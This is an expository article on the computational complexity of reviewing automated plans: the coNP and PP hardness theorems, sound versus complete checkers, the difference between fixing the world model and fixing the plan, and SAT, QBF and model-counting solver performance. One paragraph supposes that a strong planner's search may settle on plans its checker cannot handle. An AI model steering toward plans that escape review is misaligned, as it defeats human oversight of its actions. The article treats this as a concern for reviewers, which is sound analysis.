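# Does worst-case complexity predict how hard real plans are to review?

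## What does it mean to check a plan, and why is it hard in theory?

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner takes a description of a situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and returns a plan. In the simplest case, the plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2022) distinguish three classes of problem in *Answer Set Planning*, a survey of planners built on logic programming. Classical planning assumes that the starting situation is fully known and that the effects of every action are certain. Conformant planning allows for unknown facts about the start, or for actions with more than one possible outcome, and the plan has to work in every case. Conditional planning adds actions that gather information, so a plan can branch on what the executor finds.

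A reviewer, the person or body that decides whether a plan goes ahead, checks whether the plan will reach its goal. This is a separate task from finding the plan. When there is no uncertainty, the reviewer can simulate the plan once and look at the end result. Around 2000, theorists proved that checking a plan under uncertainty belongs to a family of problems for which nobody has a method that is fast on every input. People disagree about how much this should worry a reviewer. Judging that disagreement requires the exact terms of the theorems, starting with what a plan is tested against.

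### World models and conformant plans

A checker is a procedure that tests a plan against a world model, a formal description of facts, actions and effects. Palacios and Geffner (2014), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, describe the world model in a common form with four parts: a set of yes-or-no facts, a set of logical conditions on the starting state, a set of actions, and a goal. An action may have preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and conditional effects, which happen only if certain facts hold at that moment.

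An initial state is a possible state of the world before the plan starts, with every fact either true or false and all the starting conditions met. If n facts are unknown, there can be up to 2^n initial states. A plan works from an initial state if each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and every goal fact holds at the end. A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that works from every possible initial state, without the executor observing the world along the way.

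Palacios and Geffner give a small example. An object is at location l1 or at location l2, nobody knows which, and it must end up at l3. The hand starts empty. The action pick(l) picks up the object if the hand is empty and the object is at l; if the hand already holds the object, pick(l) puts it down at l instead. The action drop(l) puts the object down at l if the hand holds it. Neither action has preconditions, so an attempt to pick up something that is not there simply does nothing. Here is the plan pick(l1), drop(l3), pick(l2), drop(l3) from both initial states:

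| After the action | Object started at l1 | Object started at l2 |
|---|---|---|
| pick(l1) | in the hand | at l2 |
| drop(l3) | at l3 | at l2 |
| pick(l2) | at l3 | in the hand |
| drop(l3) | at l3 | at l3 |

Both columns end at l3, so the plan is conformant. Without the first drop, the plan is pick(l1), pick(l2), drop(l3), which still works if the object started at l2. If the object started at l1, the first action puts it in the hand, the second puts it down at l2, and the third does nothing because the hand is empty, so the object stays at l2. Starting with the object at l1 is therefore a counterexample, an initial state from which the plan fails, and one counterexample is enough to show that a plan is not conformant.

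The example also shows why the number of initial states is "up to" 2^n. Two facts are unknown: whether the object is at l1 and whether it is at l2. These would allow four combinations, but the object is in exactly one of the two places, so only two are possible.

### The cost of trying everything

You can correctly check any plan whose actions have certain effects by filling in a table like the one above, with a column for every initial state, but the table may need too many columns. Suppose a computer could simulate the whole plan from a billion initial states every second, which is generous, since it leaves a billionth of a second for each run. With 30 unknown facts and no conditions linking them, the check takes about a second. With 40 it takes 18 minutes, with 50 about 13 days, with 60 about 36 years, and with 100 about 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle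 only about ten more unknown facts in the same time.

An ordinary plan can have sixty unknowns, such as a plan to service sixty pumps, any of which may be broken. If the pumps had nothing to do with one another, a reviewer would check the plan pump by pump rather than by brute force. Palacios and Geffner's conformant width, a number computed from the world model, bounds how many pieces of initial uncertainty must be considered together. The brute-force figures therefore show only that one method is hopeless. The theorems address whether some cleverer method always avoids the blow-up.

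### The theorems

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the running time of the best method grows with the length of the input. An instance is one input, here a world model and a plan. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program decides in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, describe two related classes by the evidence they allow. NP contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can verify in polynomial time, and coNP contains those where a "no" answer has one. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class.

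Checking a conformant plan fits naturally in coNP because a bad plan has a counterexample that a single simulation can verify. No comparably short proof that a plan is good is known to exist in general.

Palacios and Geffner credit the hardness of checking to four earlier papers, but two of those prove theorems about finding plans instead. The clearest statement about checking comes from Eiter, Faber and colleagues (2001). *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* shows that checking a given plan is coNP-complete if a program can tell in polynomial time whether an action, carried out in a given state, leads to any legal next state. STRIPS, the classic planning formalism in which every action has a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete, meets this condition trivially. Some richer languages don't, because their rules about how facts depend on each other can make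 it hard to work out whether a plan gets stuck. For those languages, checking is Pi-2-P-complete, one level above NP and coNP in the hierarchy of complexity classes. The condition is easy to miss; in a footnote, Eiter and colleagues thank a colleague for pointing out that the coNP bound in an earlier draft depended on it.

Any logical formula built from clauses, such as "(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x2) and (not x2)", can be turned into a plan-checking problem. The variables are the unknown facts, so each possible initial state assigns true or false to every variable. The only action makes the goal true if at least one clause is false, and the plan is to take that action once. This plan is conformant exactly when every assignment violates some clause, which means the formula is unsatisfiable. The example formula is unsatisfiable, as checking all four assignments confirms, so its plan is conformant.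 Without the last clause, the plan fails when x1 and x2 are both true, because no clause is violated and the goal stays false. A fast plan checker would therefore give a fast way to decide whether a formula is unsatisfiable, which is the standard coNP-complete problem. So checking is hard even for a one-action plan with certain effects.

Length matters much more for finding plans than for checking them. Eiter and colleagues cite an earlier proof that finding a conformant plan of polynomial length is complete for Sigma-2-P, the class of problems with the form "there is an X such that for all Y, a condition holds". Here X is the plan, Y is the initial state, and the condition is that the plan works. Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, show that without a limit on length, the problem becomes complete for EXPSPACE, the class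 of problems solvable with exponential memory. This is because n facts allow 2^n states and therefore 2^(2^n) sets of states. At each point in the plan, the states the executor cannot rule out form one such set, and the shortest plan may have to pass through an enormous number of them. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, proves that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete even if the effect of every action is certain and only the initial state is unknown. Classical planning is complete for PSPACE, which allows only polynomial memory.

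This explosion does not carry over to checking, because the plan is part of the checker's input. Running time is measured against the combined length of the plan and the world model, so a checker is allowed correspondingly more time for a very long plan.

Reviewers often accept a plan that will probably work, even if it isn't certain to. A plan's success probability is the probability that it reaches its goal, given uncertainty about the initial state and the effects of its actions. Littman and colleagues illustrate this with a sand castle. Digging a moat succeeds half the time. Erecting the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is none. The plan "dig, dig, erect" produces a moat with probability 3/4, so it succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4, or 0.4375.

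Allowing a plan to fail sometimes makes exact checking harder, at least under the usual assumptions about complexity classes. Littman and colleagues prove that deciding whether a plan's success probability exceeds a given threshold is PP-complete. PP is the class for deciding whether a majority of cases succeed, and it contains both NP and coNP. Counting how many cases succeed belongs to #P, which Littman and colleagues describe as roughly equal in power to PP. Intuitively, one counterexample no longer rules a plan out, since a plan can fail from a million initial states and still clear a threshold of 99%. The hardness proof again needs only a single action, which flips a fair coin for every variable of a formula and reaches the goal if the formula comes out true. The plan's success probability therefore exceeds one half exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula.

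The PP result covers plans that have no loops and are no larger than the world model they come with, though Littman and colleagues call the size limit a technicality. It also assumes that the world model describes states by their facts. If the model instead lists every state, checking the same plan takes only polynomial time. The two findings are compatible because the time is polynomial in the length of the list, and the list for 60 facts has 2^60 entries. Checking plans with loops is even harder. It is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has a chance effect.

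### What "worst case" covers

All of these results concern worst-case complexity, which measures a method by its slowest run on inputs of each size. The coNP theorem implies that if P and NP differ, as most theorists believe, then no checker that is always right can run in polynomial time. For any polynomial time limit, such a checker will exceed the limit on some arbitrarily large instances.

As Eiter and colleagues point out, nobody has proved that the classes between P and PSPACE are distinct, although nearly everyone expects it. If they are distinct, coNP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time method for checking a plan, but the familiar claim that checking takes exponential time in the worst case rests on a stronger conjecture about satisfiability. Finding conformant plans of unlimited length, however, is EXPSPACE-complete, and theorists have proved that such problems have no polynomial-time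 method.

The theorem leaves open which instances are hard and how many there are, and these questions matter more to a reviewer. It cannot identify particular hard instances because no single instance is hard for every checker. For any one plan, a trivial program could store the right answer in advance. Hardness is a property of the whole infinite collection of instances, and two checkers can have trouble with quite different instances. The theorem would hold if one in ten instances were hard, or if there were only one hard instance at each of infinitely many sizes.

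Worst-case complexity also doesn't show the size at which checking becomes impractical. On the figures above, a checker whose running time doubles with every additional unknown fact becomes impractical at around 60 facts. If the time doubled only with every hundredth additional fact, it would still grow exponentially, but the checker would get through 3,000 facts in about a second.

### Two ways for a checker to fail

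If P and NP differ, the theorem rules out a checker that is both fast and correct on every plan. Real checkers give up some speed or some correctness, and it matters a great deal which.

A checker is sound if it never approves a bad plan and complete if it approves every good plan. Brute-force checking is both sound and complete, but slow. Neither property is very useful alone, because a checker that rejects every plan is sound and one that approves every plan is complete.

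A more useful sound checker marks each fact as definitely true, definitely false, or unknown. It goes through the plan once, updates the marks after each action, and approves the plan if every goal fact ends as definitely true. Palacios and Geffner study a translation, K0, that works this way, and prove that it is sound but incomplete. In their pick-and-drop problem, the object starts at either l1 or l2, so its presence at each is marked unknown. Whether the hand holds anything is unknown after pick(l1), and whether the object is at l3 is unknown after drop(l3) and remains so to the end. The checker never confirms the four-step plan, although the plan is conformant, because the marks don't record that the object is in one place or the other. Palacios and Geffner fix this by keeping separate marks for each case ("if it started at l1, it is now at l3") and combining them when all the cases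 agree. With a case for every initial state, the method is complete but exponentially large in the worst case.

The opposite compromise is to simulate the plan from a sample of initial states and approve it if every run succeeds. This checker is complete, because a conformant plan succeeds from every initial state, but it is not sound. If it sampled only the initial state with the object at l2, it would approve the three-step plan that leaves the object in the wrong place half the time, assuming the two starting points are equally likely.

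A review can leave a good plan unconfirmed or approve a bad one. Which error occurs can depend on how the reviewer handles timeouts, even if the checker's logic stays the same. Suppose a checker is always right when it finishes but sometimes runs out of time. If the reviewer rejects every plan on which the checker times out, the review process is sound but incomplete. If the reviewer approves those plans, the process is complete but unsound. Soundness is also relative to the world model, so a sound checker's approval guarantees nothing about facts the model leaves out.

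### The disagreement

Some people hold that the theorems are little help in predicting how hard real plans are to check. Programs routinely solve large instances of problems that are just as hard in the worst case; SAT solvers, which search for satisfying assignments of logical formulas, are the usual example. The hardness proofs use instances that encode arbitrary formulas, whereas the plans that organisations draw up tend to have parts that interact only a little. Palacios and Geffner report that most benchmark problems have bounded conformant width, and for such problems their complete translation stays polynomial in size. On this view, a reviewer learns more from how checkers have performed on similar plans than from any worst-case result.

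Others hold that the worst case is what counts, because a planner's search will replace ordinary practice as the source of plans. Solvers' good record comes mostly from instances that nobody chose for their difficulty. A strong planner searches a vast number of candidate plans for one that scores well, and if the checker cannot handle some of the high-scoring plans, the search may settle on exactly those, even if the planner does not intend it. On this view, how often hard instances arose in the past is a poor guide, and a reviewer needs assurance that covers the hardest plan the planner could submit.

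## Is the difficulty in the plan or in the world model?

The theorems treat a world model and a plan as one input, so they show only that some pairs are hard to check. Most reviewers don't face arbitrary pairs. A body that approves maintenance work at a power station, for example, might write one world model of the station and check every plan against it for years. If the hard pairs all involve contrived world models, that reviewer has little to worry about, but if an ordinary world model admits hard plans, keeping to one world model offers no protection. The hardness proofs are a good place to look for which case holds, because each encodes a logical formula in the world model, the plan or both.

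### Where the published proofs put the formula

Eiter and colleagues put the formula in the world model. In their proof, as in the one-action example above, the rules for the action's effect encode the formula's clauses, and the plan is to take that action once. The plan is the same for every formula, so it contains no information about the formula.

They also show that checking stays coNP-complete if the plan has no steps. An empty plan works if the goal holds in every initial state. To encode a formula made of clauses, the world model can include a rule that makes the goal true in any initial state where some clause is false. The goal then holds in every initial state exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. In this case, the difficulty has nothing to do with actions.

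The proofs about success probability follow the same pattern. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 2013) builds a world model with only one action. The first time the action is taken, it picks a random assignment, and the second time, it checks whether that assignment satisfies the formula. The formula is part of the action's description, which is a circuit of logic gates that outputs the probability of moving from one state to another. Whatever the formula, the plan is to take the action twice.

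These proofs give a reviewer with one world model little reason to worry. Each hard world model comes with only one plan, so the reviewer has a single yes-or-no question to answer. Even if that took a year of computing time, the reviewer could do it once and save the answer.

### Holding one side still

Database theorists met the same issue earlier. The time to answer a query depends on the query and on the database, and the two usually differ enormously in size. Vardi (1982), in *The Complexity of Relational Query Languages*, separated the ways of measuring the cost. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2012) list three of them: data complexity, in which the query stays the same and the database varies; query complexity, in which the database stays the same and the query varies; and combined complexity, in which both vary. The distinction carries over to plan checking if the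 plan takes the place of the query and the world model takes the place of the database:

| Measure | Databases | Plan checking |
|---|---|---|
| Data complexity | one query, any database | one plan, any world model |
| Query complexity | one database, any query | one world model, any plan |
| Combined complexity | any query, any database | any plan, any world model |

The choice of complexity measure can change how hard a problem appears. According to *On the Complexity of Database Queries*, the combined complexity of a query language is typically one exponential higher than its data complexity. Database researchers mostly prefer data complexity because a typical query is so much smaller than the database that its size can be treated as constant.

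The theorems about plan checking are usually quoted as results about combined complexity. But the proofs by Eiter and colleagues and by Goldsmith and colleagues keep the plan fixed, so they show that the data complexity alone is coNP-complete or PP-complete. The middle row of the table applies to the reviewer at the power station. Database researchers hold one side fixed because it is small, but this reviewer does so because it stays in use for a long time.

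In one published case, the difficulty clearly comes from the plan. Littman and colleagues found that when the world model lists every state, a plan with a definite order of steps can be checked quickly. They also consider plans that leave the order of some steps open. In their sand castle example, one such plan has three digs and two attempts to erect the castle, with at least two digs before each attempt. Two orders fit this plan, and they succeed with probability 0.65625 and 0.671875. A cautious reviewer would judge the plan by its worst order. Littman and colleagues prove that this check is coNP-complete in general, even though the world model still lists every state. Twenty steps in no particular order can come in about 2.4 billion billion orders, regardless of the world model.

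A reviewer could insist on a definite order, but an ordinary sequence of actions might also be hard to review. Formally, it isn't if the world model never changes, because the number of initial states is then a constant and brute force takes time proportional to the length of the plan. With 20 unknown facts, checking a thousand-step plan this way takes only about a billion action steps. With 60, the constant is about a billion billion, so the guarantee is useless in practice. Database theory has a similar weakness, since a method that takes time N^q, where N is the size of the database and q the size of the query, counts as polynomial for any fixed q, however large.

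A more useful version of the question lets the world model grow with the number of unknown facts but depend on nothing else. There is one world model for 10 unknown facts, one for 11, and so on, so nobody can adapt the model to a particular formula. If checking is still hard, the difficulty must come from the plan.

### A plan that carries the formula

Haslum and Jonsson came close to this in a remark about branching plans. They make a small change to each action in a world model and add some facts and actions, how many depending only on the number of facts already there. A fixed sequence of actions can then have the same effect as a list of instructions such as "if this formula holds, take that action", with any formula as the condition. The sequence evaluates the formula piece by piece and stores the intermediate results in two extra facts. Haslum and Jonsson wanted to show that finding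 a limited kind of branching plan is no harder than finding a conformant one, but their construction also lets a plan contain any formula.

We can use the same idea to answer the question directly. The world model below is derived in the style of the standard reductions and is not a published theorem, but readers can check every step by hand.

- The facts x1 to xn are unknown, and every combination of them is possible.
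- Two further facts, sat and fail, are false at the start.
- For each literal l (a variable or its negation, such as x1 or not-x1) there is an action note(l), which makes sat true if l is true and otherwise does nothing.
- The action close makes fail true if sat is false when the action begins. In either case, sat is false afterwards.
- The goal is that fail is true.

No action has a precondition. With 60 unknown facts, the world model has 62 facts and 121 actions, and the effect of each action depends on at most one fact. The model contains no formula.

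The plan built from a formula handles the clauses one at a time. For each clause, it notes all of the literals and then runs close. When the plan reaches close, sat is true if at least one literal in the clause is true, so close makes fail true only if the clause is false. No action makes fail false again, so at the end fail is true exactly when the initial state makes at least one clause false. The plan is therefore conformant exactly when every assignment violates some clause, which means the formula is unsatisfiable.

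The plan for the formula (x1 or x2) and (x1 or not-x2) and (not-x1 or x2) and (not-x1 or not-x2) has four blocks of three steps. The first block is note(x1), note(x2), close. If both variables are false, neither note does anything, so sat is still false when close begins, and fail becomes true. In the other three initial states, at least one note makes sat true, so close leaves fail unchanged. The table shows the value of fail after each block.

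| Steps taken | Clause just closed | x1, x2 both true | only x1 true | only x2 true | both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x1 or x2 | false | false | false | true |
| 6 | x1 or not-x2 | false | false | true | true |
| 9 | not-x1 or x2 | false | true | true | true |
| 12 | not-x1 or not-x2 | true | true | true | true |

After 12 steps, `fail` is true in every column, so the plan is conformant, as it should be for an unsatisfiable formula. Without the last clause, the plan has 9 steps and does not work from one initial state, where x1 and x2 are both true. That is the only assignment that satisfies the shorter formula.

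If each unknown fact is independently true with probability 1/2, the 9-step plan succeeds with probability 3/4. In general, a plan built from a formula with s satisfying assignments succeeds with probability 1 − s/2^n. Anyone who can compute this probability exactly can therefore count the satisfying assignments, which is the standard #P problem. Deciding whether the plan succeeds less than half the time is equivalent to deciding whether most assignments satisfy the formula, which Littman and colleagues call a classic PP-complete problem.

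The plan is about as long as the formula, with one step for each literal and one for each clause. So a fast checker for this family of world models could quickly test whether any given formula is unsatisfiable. Checking is coNP-complete here, and all the difficulty comes from the plan.

A small change in the plan can make it much harder to check. The example is easy for a computer at any size because there is a fast satisfiability test for formulas with at most two literals in each clause. With three literals in each clause, the problem is coNP-complete again. A reviewer with this world model could quickly check any plan that takes at most two notes before each close, but would have no method that is fast on every plan once three are allowed. Even when the reviewer can quickly tell whether a plan always works, they can still have no fast way to compute how often it works, because Leslie Valiant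 proved in 1979 that counting satisfying assignments is #P-complete even for clauses of two variables with no negations.

Studying the world model in advance would not solve the problem. Suppose a reviewer spent years summarizing a world model with n unknown facts, kept the summary no longer than some fixed power of n, and could then use it to check any plan quickly. The reviewer could also use it to decide quickly whether any formula with n variables and three literals in each clause is satisfiable. If such summaries existed for every n, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

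The construction has a serious limitation, because its goal can also be reached in one step, by taking close at the start, when sat is certainly false. Any checker can confirm that plan. So the construction proves that a fixed world model can admit plans that are hard to check, but nobody who wanted to reach this goal would need such a plan. It also doesn't identify a formula that an actual solver would fail on, and finding such formulas is a separate subject.

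### Which world models are safe to fix

The difficulty in the construction comes from sat and fail. Before the first step, the unknown facts are independent. After note(x1), sat is true exactly when x1 is true, so the two are unknown but linked. By the end of the plan, fail can depend on every initially unknown fact, which is why the conformant width of this world model is n. Splitting into cases on x1 alone doesn't settle whether the 12-step plan works, because if x1 is true, the first two clauses hold but the other two still depend on x2.

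Haslum and Jonsson describe a condition that rules this out. In what they call a T-F-U state, each fact is either known or independent of all the others, so marking each fact as true, false or unknown, as the one-pass checker described earlier does, loses no information. Some actions always lead from one T-F-U state to another, most simply those whose effects are certain and never depend on the current state. If a world model starts in a T-F-U state and all its actions preserve this property, one pass with these marks is enough to check any plan. The marks fail at the first step of the formula-carrying plan, because note(x1) makes sat unknown but not independent of the other facts.

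Effects that depend on unknown facts can also be harmless if the dependence stays local. Suppose each of sixty pumps may be working or broken, and every action reads and changes only the facts about one pump. Any plan then splits into sixty separate plans with two initial states each, and 120 short simulations check it completely. Now suppose the pumps share a latch. One set of actions trips the latch if a given pump works, another set trips it if a given pump is broken, and a routine raises an alarm if nothing has tripped the latch, then resets it. If the goal depends on the alarm, this is the formula-carrying world model with n = 60. A reviewer could easily miss the change, since two facts and some simple actions are enough to connect the sixty problems.

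Fixing the world model is therefore a dependable remedy only if its actions cannot make many unknown facts interact. But interaction doesn't always make a plan hard to check. Suppose a switch replaces the latch, each pump has an action that flips the switch if the pump works, and the goal is for the switch to end where it started. The switch's final position can depend on all sixty pumps, but the plan is conformant exactly when it takes each pump's action an even number of times, so a checker only has to count. This shortcut depends on the switch responding to every working pump in the same way, whatever came before. It fails if someone adds the latch, the routine that reads it and a goal that depends on the alarm.

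## Why do solvers handle problems that are hard in theory?

A reviewer can check a conformant plan with a SAT solver, a program that either finds an assignment that satisfies a logical formula or reports that none exists. The formula describes an initial state from which the plan fails, so a satisfying assignment gives a counterexample to the plan. Much of the optimism about checking plans comes from how well SAT solvers perform.

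### Turning a plan check into a formula

The pick-and-drop plan from the first section is small enough to translate by hand. The object starts at l1 or l2, and the plan is pick(l1), drop(l3), pick(l2), drop(l3). In the initial state, the variable a is true if the object starts at l1, and b is true if it starts at l2. Each step adds a variable for a fact it may change and a constraint that relates the new variable to earlier ones.

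| Part of the check | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Initial state | exactly one of a and b is true |
| Step 1, pick(l1) | h1 (the hand holds the object) is true exactly when a is true |
| Step 2, drop(l3) | c2 (the object is at l3) is true exactly when h1 is true |
| Step 3, pick(l2) | h3 (the hand holds the object) is true exactly when b is true |
| Step 4, drop(l3) | c4 (the object is at l3) is true exactly when c2 or h3 is true |
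| Failure | c4 is false |

The last row encodes the plan's failure, so any satisfying assignment would be a counterexample, but none exists. If c4 is false, then c2 and h3 are both false. Since c2 is false, h1 and a are false. Since h3 is false, b is false, which contradicts the first row. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", and the reviewer treats that as approval.

The three-step plan without the first drop gives a satisfiable formula. The solver returns an assignment in which a is true and b is false. This is the counterexample found earlier, in which the object starts at l1 and never reaches l3.

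Larger world models need only small additions. If actions have preconditions, the failure row becomes "some precondition is false when its step starts, or some goal fact is false at the end". If an action has several possible outcomes, an extra variable records which one occurs, and the solver searches over outcomes as well as initial states. The formula grows roughly in proportion to the plan. A 1,000-step plan in which each step may change five facts needs about 5,000 variables beyond those for the initial state. That is small for current solvers, which can handle some formulas with millions of variables and clauses (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026, *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*).

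### How a solver avoids trying everything

With 60 unknown facts, a solver that tried every initial state would be as slow as brute force. Since the late 1990s, most solvers have avoided this with conflict-driven clause learning. The following formula shows how it works.

1. x1 or x2
2. x1 or not-x2
3. not-x1 or x3
4. not-x1 or not-x3 or x4
5. not-x3 or not-x4
6. x5 or x6

A solver might process it like this:

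- No clause forces a value yet, so the solver guesses that x5 is true. This satisfies clause 6.
- Still nothing is forced, so it guesses that x1 is true.
- Clause 3 now forces x3 to be true, and clause 4 then forces x4 to be true.
- Clause 5 is violated, because x3 and x4 are both true. This is a conflict.
- The solver traces the conflict back. Clause 4 forced x4, so the solver combines clauses 4 and 5 to eliminate x4, which gives "not-x1 or not-x3". Clause 3 forced x3, and combining again gives "not-x1".
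- The solver adds "not-x1" to the formula as a learned clause. The clause holds regardless of any guess, so the solver discards both guesses and sets x1 to false.
- Clause 1 forces x2 to be true, which violates clause 2. There are no guesses left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

The learned clause matters because the guess about x5 had nothing to do with the conflict. Suppose the solver had guessed the values of fifty unrelated variables before reaching x1. An older solver that only backtracked would undo its latest guess, try the other value, and reach the same two dead ends again. It would repeat this for every combination of the fifty values, about a million billion times. With clause learning, the solver reaches each dead end once.

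Modern solvers add many refinements to this loop. They usually guess variables that appeared in recent conflicts, restart often while keeping most of what they have learned, and delete learned clauses that seem of little use. They also simplify the formula before and during the search.

Each combining step uses a rule called resolution, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not-x". Every learned clause follows from earlier clauses by this rule, so when a solver finds a formula unsatisfiable, its learned clauses amount to a proof that another program can check. This check matters when a reviewer treats "unsatisfiable" as approval, because a solver bug could otherwise get a bad plan approved.

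A solver bug is a realistic worry. *The QBF Gallery 2026* (Peyrer and Pulina, 2026) reports on a competition for solvers of QBF, the extension of SAT in which "for all" can alternate with "there is". On one formula, from a Connect Four position, six solver configurations answered "unsatisfiable" and thirteen answered "satisfiable". A certificate showed that the formula was satisfiable, and the organisers disqualified the six. The developers of some of these configurations later traced the fault to one build of a simplification program they had included. In a plan check, a wrong "unsatisfiable" would have meant approving a plan that had a counterexample.

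### What solvers can do now

The SAT Competition, held in most years since 2002, is the main public test of SAT solvers. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best solver in the main track solved 327 of 400 formulas, or 82%, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. An "unsatisfiable" answer counted only if a checker confirmed the proof within 45,000 seconds.

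The organisers of the 2026 event planned to use between 300 and 600 formulas and required certificates for both kinds of answer, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. The main-track winner solved 276 within the same time limit, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by SAtRes, a Karlsruhe research group that took part. Its success rate could be anywhere from 46% to 92%, depending on how many formulas the event used, so the 2025 rate is more useful.

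Extra hardware helped little in the 2026 results. The main track gives each solver up to 5,000 seconds per formula without parallel computation. One parallel solver solved 300 formulas with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. The 800-core run allowed 32 times as much processor time as the main track but, if the tracks used the same formulas, added only 25 to the total. The programs differ and parallel solvers lose some efficiency, but such a small gain is what one would expect if the time needed for the remaining formulas rises steeply.

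These percentages don't measure how likely a solver is to handle an ordinary plan. The organisers want challenging formulas, so the competition leaves out much of the routine work that solvers do every day. The formulas are also not a sample of plans.

A SAT solver is enough to check a given conformant plan, because the plan is fixed and the only question is whether it fails from some initial state. Finding a plan is a QBF problem, because the solver must decide whether some plan works from every initial state. A typical QBF solver proposes a candidate, uses a SAT solver to look for a counterexample, adds any it finds to the constraints and tries again. A planner built this way therefore checks many plans to find one that works, so QBF results are more relevant to the planner's task than to the reviewer's.

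Those results are weaker. Peyrer and Pulina's main track had 306 formulas and a limit of 900 seconds, and the winner solved 154 of them, or 50%. All the eligible solvers together solved 188, or 61%. Raising the memory limit from 8 to 128 gigabytes made no significant difference. The organisers had removed new formulas that every solver could solve, so the set was deliberately hard. Some of the formulas came from games and encode whether a player can win within a certain number of moves whatever the opponents do. This is close to the problem of finding a plan that works in every case.

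Computing a success probability requires counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. This problem is called model counting because a satisfying assignment is also called a model in logic. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023* (Fichte and Hecher, 2025) describes the weighted version, in which each variable has one weight for being true and another for being false. An assignment's weight is the product of the weights of its values, and the counter adds up the weights of all satisfying assignments. If the weights are the probabilities of independent unknown facts, the sum is the probability that the formula is true.

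Their example is the formula (a or b) and (c or d), where the variables are true with probability 0.75, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6. Nine assignments satisfy it, and their weights add up to 0.759. Because the two clauses share no variables, a counter can also multiply their probabilities. The first is true with probability 1 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.825 and the second with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92, which again gives 0.759. Counters depend heavily on splitting formulas this way and have few shortcuts when everything is connected. Unlike a SAT solver, they cannot stop at the first satisfying assignment.

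Exact counters therefore tend to reach their limits on smaller formulas than SAT solvers do, though they are improving. Soos and Meel's counter Ganak 2 solved 1,121 of 1,600 formulas (70%) from past counting competitions within an hour each, while the previous best counter solved 1,032 (*Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, 2025). Programs that only estimate the count can handle larger formulas.

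| Problem | What it answers about a plan | Formulas | Time limit | Solved by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (2025) | Does this plan always work? | 400 | 5,000 s | 327 (82%) |
| QBF (2026) | Is there a plan that always works? | 306 | 900 s | 154 (50%) |
| Counting (2025) | How often does this plan work? | 1,600 | 3,600 s | 1,121 (70%) |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the organisers chose each set of formulas to challenge the solvers available at the time for that problem. So the higher percentage for counting doesn't mean that counting is easier than QBF in practice.

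### Explanations for the success

Clause learning explains how a solver can skip large parts of a search, but not why a few learned clauses so often suffice. Moshe Vardi pointed out in 2014 that theorists still did not understand why SAT solving works so well in practice. The usual answer is that formulas from real applications have hidden structure, and researchers have tried to define that structure precisely.

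Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed one possible explanation in *Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity* (2003). A set of variables is a strong backdoor if a fast method can solve the rest of the formula whatever values those variables take. In the six-clause example, x1 alone is a strong backdoor, because forced values lead to a conflict whether x1 is true or false. A satisfiable formula needs only a weak backdoor, a set of variables for which some choice of values lets the fast method find a satisfying assignment. In a logistics planning formula with nearly 7,000 variables, Williams and colleagues found a backdoor of only 12 variables, which have 4,096 possible combinations of values.

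This is less encouraging for checking plans than it sounds. The logistics formula asked whether a plan existed, and it was satisfiable. A formula that checks a good plan is unsatisfiable, so it needs a strong backdoor. Philip Kilby and colleagues found in 2005 that, for a solver without clause learning, a formula's difficulty correlated with the size of its strong backdoors but not its weak ones. A small backdoor also helps only if the solver's rules for choosing variables lead to it, because there are about 3 × 10^37 ways to choose 12 variables from 7,000, too many to try.

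Another possible explanation is community structure. If you draw a dot for each variable and a line between any two that appear in the same clause, the dots in formulas from industry tend to fall into clusters, with many lines inside each cluster and few between them. Zack Newsham and colleagues reported in 2014 that measures of this clustering predicted solving time better than the numbers of variables and clauses did. Clustering might help because a solver can deal with one cluster at a time and learn short clauses about how it affects the others.

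But clustering doesn't guarantee that a formula is easy. Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved in 2016 that SAT remains NP-hard when restricted to formulas with good community structure. They also showed that, in some parameter ranges, almost all unsatisfiable random formulas generated to look clustered need exponentially long resolution proofs. So industrial formulas may be easy because of some other feature that accompanies their clustering.

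Treewidth, which measures how far the same drawing is from a tree, does come with a guarantee. A tree has treewidth 1, and a drawing that connects every variable to every other has a treewidth one less than the number of variables. A formula with treewidth k can be solved in time that is exponential in k but only polynomial in the formula's length. Albert Atserias, Johannes Fichte and Marc Thurley showed in 2011 that a simplified clause-learning solver, which guesses at random and restarts often, also takes polynomial time for any fixed treewidth, though the polynomial's exponent grows with the treewidth. But solvers handle many industrial formulas whose treewidths are too large for either bound to be useful.

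In 2017, Ed Zulkoski and colleagues compared several of these measures on nearly 7,000 industrial and specially constructed formulas. Each measure correlated only weakly with solving time, but some combinations predicted it much better. In 2021, Chunxiao Li and colleagues proposed a refined version of community structure based on clusters within clusters. It separated easy industrial formulas from hard random and constructed ones very accurately, and it avoided some known counterexamples to ordinary community structure. They also observed that no measure proposed by then both correlated strongly with solving time and provided a mathematical guarantee for a large share of industrial formulas.

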